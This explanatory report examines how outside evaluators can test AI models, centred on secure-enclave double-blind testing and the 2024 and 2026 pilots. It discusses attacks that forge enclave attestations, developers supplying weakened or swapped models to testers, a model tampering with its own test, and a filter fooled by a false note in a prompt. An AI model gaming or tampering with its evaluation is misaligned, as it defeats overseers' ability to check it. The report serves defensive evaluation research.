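A stated queue order would help when several companies want a test before launch. An evaluator could test finished models in the order they arrive and publish the reasons for any exception, such as an urgent danger. The evaluator would have to turn away unfinished models, or companies would submit early versions just to hold a place.

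Evaluators could also turn private advice into public guidance. For example, once Anthropic had repaired the filters that accepted a false note, the testers could have advised all developers, without revealing the attack, to make sure their filters don't trust unverified claims in a prompt. Before a test begins, the evaluator and developer could also agree in writing on the model version, tools, token budget and scoring rule to reduce later disputes.

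That agreement has to leave out the tasks. The closest AI equivalent to a drug trial is a study that measures how much a model helps people do laboratory work. Even in such a study, a developer that knew the exact procedure could suppress the model's help with that procedure alone.

AI testing would also need a shorter timetable than the FDA's. The FDA has 45 days to assess a trial plan, which is longer than AI testers usually get with a model. An evaluator could save time by agreeing on standard terms with each developer once a year, before any particular model is ready.

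Drug companies also accept this system because they can't sell a new medicine without the FDA's approval and risk prosecution if they falsify their data. AISI can't block a release or punish a developer that submits a weakened model. If it let companies run agreed tests themselves, it would have to trust much of what they reported.

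## Testing inside a secure enclave: the 2026 double-blind pilot

Evaluators who test a model on its developer's servers expose their test items to the developer. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable asset. A double-blind evaluation tries to avoid both risks by running the test on a machine that hides the items from the developer and the weights from the tester. On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such test of a leading company's unpublished model weights.

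*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines the problem using sets. *P*<sub>D</sub> is what the developer wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>T</sub> is what the tester needs from the developer. *P*<sub>T</sub> is what the tester wants to keep private, and *R*<sub>D</sub> is what the developer needs from the tester. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs something the other wants to keep private, that is, when *P*<sub>D</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>T</sub> and *P*<sub>T</sub> overlaps with *R*<sub>D</sub>.

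The second overlap is less obvious because a developer doesn't need to read the test items. It does want assurance that the tester is staying within agreed limits, though, and the easiest way to get that is to watch the test. Bucknall and colleagues found that most proposals for secure testing protected only the developer. They add that the creators of ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set because they didn't want to send their fully private one through a company's servers.

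### How an enclave shows what it is running

*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues, starts with two risks of using a cloud company. The company could read the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer requested and return false results. A secure enclave guards against both, using secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip.

The chip creates a temporary key when the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, so a technician who inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. The key stays inside dedicated hardware, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops.

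The enclave shows which program is running by using hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Changing even one letter of a file gives a different hash. With SHA-256, a common hashing method, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the test program. The chip then signs the hashes with a private key derived from secrets burned into it.

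The signed report is called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each participant sends a random number that must appear in the report, which stops the host from passing off an old report as a new one. The report also includes a new public key, which participants use to encrypt what they send to the enclave.

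A hash is useful only to someone who knows what it should be. The method therefore calls for reproducible builds, meaning that anyone who compiles the public source code gets an identical file and hash. Participants without the skill to do this can rely on others, because one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The lowest-level firmware is not public, so everyone must trust the chip's manufacturer for that part.

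If an administrator could log in after the attestation, they could change the program or copy the data, so the enclave's operating system disables remote login, the keyboard and the screen.

### From two millionaires to a model test

Trask and colleagues explain the next step with a classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances to each other. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program, and both read the program and check its hash. Suppose the first then uploads a balance of $3 million and the second uploads $5 million. The program reports that the second is richer, deletes both numbers and shuts down.

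A model test is harder because the programs may be secret as well as the data. The code that runs a model can reveal its design, and the tester's scoring code can reveal the test method. But both consist largely of basic operations found in public software libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers. Each side can therefore hide parts of its code while a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

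The full procedure runs on PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester prepares its prompts and scoring code.
2. One side rents and starts the enclave. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Both sides request an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a fake model or fake test for the other to practise with.
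5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and sends the result to one or both sides, as agreed beforehand. It then shuts down.

The encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work.

### A rehearsal in 2024 and a real test in 2026

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe an earlier trial by OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. Neither side had anything secret in the enclave, although *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the weights as remaining "private to Anthropic".

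In the trial, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and computing the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the steps done by people took the rest, about 96% of the time.

In the 2026 pilot, both sides used material they wanted to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite first, followed by a government body, Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes AVERI as an unusually action-oriented think tank.

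| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test material | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | Unused AILuminate prompts (AVERI); a private set on harmful content in Singapore's context (Singapore AISI) |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Main processor's security technology | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| AI processor | Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 |

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's replies, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the replies. Trask and colleagues don't publish the scores or the number of prompts.

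The pilot used a modest model. *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available* (Kilpatrick and Gleicher, 2025) introduced it in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest of its family, so it had been on sale for more than a year when the pilot was announced. The pilot shows that a large developer will put real weights into an enclave with an outsider's test. It is still unknown whether the developer would do so with its best model in the few days before a launch.

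### How much the testers had to trust Google

An enclave protects a customer's data as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. Most cloud companies have little reason to spy on that data, but in this pilot the cloud company was also the developer whose model was being tested.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation reports. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and its expected hashes, and outsiders have validated Google's build process. But the build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical copy to compare.

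AVERI also couldn't check all of the code that ran beside its prompts, a limitation it knew about and accepted. Rewriting the model's software to use only public operations would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code was neither inspected nor on the approved list.

These gaps are serious because the system was meant to replace trust with proof. Even so, the pilot protected the prompts better than a guarantee not to log them would have. Someone at Google would have had to steal them, whereas an engineer can copy an ordinary log into training data by mistake.

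Bucknall and colleagues suggest another solution, a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. The intermediary could have read Google's secret code on AVERI's behalf. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would need to trust the intermediary.

None of the paper's 30 authors is independent of the project. Fifteen list Google as an affiliation, including the lead author, who also lists OpenMined. The others belong to AVERI, OpenMined, MLCommons or Singapore AISI. Google was also an early funder of PySyft. The authors are open about the pilot's weaknesses, but an outside team should examine the system before a government relies on it.

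### Attacks on the hardware

Independent researchers have found more fundamental problems. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a device with about $159 of parts can defeat Intel TDX, the technology that protected the pilot's main processor. The attacker must already control the server's software and needs brief physical access to install the device.

The attack works because the processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that the data in it is current, so it can accept old data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first attack of its kind to alter an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading data from it.

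For a model test, the worst consequence is a forged attestation. A dishonest host could start an enclave that copies everything it receives but reports the hashes of the approved software. The tester would check the report, find nothing wrong and upload the prompts.

De Meulemeester and colleagues name data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and access compelled by law enforcement as possible threats. A developer that tests its model in its own data centre has the access the attack requires. There is no evidence that Google misused its access, and one of the researchers who found the flaw works at Google.

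The older AMD technology from the 2024 trial is also vulnerable. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs no physical access, in which a cloud company's own control software could read the protected memory or forge an attestation.

A connection can also reach the wrong machine when the attestation is genuine. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine after the user had verified the right one. The pilot's design also ties the connection to the attestation, so it should be tested the same way.

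Some of these weaknesses may last for years. In an earlier attack called TEE.fail, researchers extracted the keys that sign attestations, which could also undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI processors. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

Physical precautions would help against the attacks that require access to the server itself. The two sides could inspect a server together, seal it and keep it in a building that neither controls. They could also rent one from a cloud company with no stake in the result, but the largest cloud companies build AI models too. If Anthropic tested a model on Microsoft's cloud, for example, it would be entrusting its weights to a competitor.

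### Bigger models and slower lawyers

The largest models don't fit on one processor. If each parameter takes one byte, a model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes for its weights alone. An H100 processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need at least 13 of them. But according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), Google Cloud's protected H100 service runs only on a type of machine with one H100.

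Newer hardware removes part of this obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between several AI processors in one machine. The biggest models would need many such machines with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between processors might still reveal something about a model's design.

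Trask and colleagues think computing is a smaller problem than legal agreements and code review. This matters for government testers because they get little time with each model. They could agree on terms in advance, review most of the code months earlier using a fake model, and then check only what had changed. Trask and colleagues hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser.

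### Problems that remain when the prompts stay secret

Results from an enclave can reveal information even if the prompts stay secret. If the millionaires' program accepted repeated entries, the first millionaire could enter invented balances and find the other's fortune, if it was below $8 million, to within $8 in twenty comparisons. Repeated scores can similarly help a developer tune its model to a hidden test. But both sides approve the code, so they could write a limit into it, such as one total score per model and no marks for individual questions.

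Written findings are harder to limit because the enclave protects an attack only until the tester reports it for repair. Attacks the tester withholds for scoring would stay protected.

The tester's choice of items could also still be unfair. Truong, Wang and colleagues warn in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that private benchmarks bring their own trust problems. A tester could give one company harder questions than another without either company knowing.

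Hashes could solve that problem. Before any testing, the evaluator could add a long random string to its test set, so that nobody could guess the contents, and publish the hash of the whole file. Each company's enclave would hash the file it received and attach that hash to the score. If every hash matched the published one, every company would have faced the same questions. The questions could still be faulty, and an outside expert would have to read them to find out.

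An enclave also doesn't guarantee that the public gets the model that was tested. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* calls checking this "a nontrivial problem". Bucknall and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how they ran. An AI developer usually knows when a test is happening, so it could supply a different version without needing to detect the test.

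Customers could compare a hash of the tested weights with a hash of the released weights only if the public service also ran in an enclave. Even a harmless change to the weights, such as compressing them to save money, would change the hash. The filters and standing instructions around a model also affect its behaviour, so they would need hashes too.

Testing AI agents in an enclave is also difficult because the enclave has to restrict what leaves it. A tester could put a simulated network inside, but the agent then couldn't download whatever it needed. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model that tampered with its own test, because the software's hash would no longer match. That would require repeated checks during the test, because a hash taken when the software loads doesn't reveal later changes.

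Secrecy can also make the test worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit by ARC (now METR). After reading the final report, Anthropic realised that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather tell testers more about the model than tell developers more about the test. This keeps testers independent, but they may spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

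Finally, small developers may find an enclave harder to use than large ones do. Google had its own cloud, security engineers and lawyers for the pilot. A small developer could rent a similar machine but might have nobody to review the tester's code. A state evaluator could reduce that disadvantage by offering every developer the same standard contract and a ready-made enclave that outside experts had already checked.
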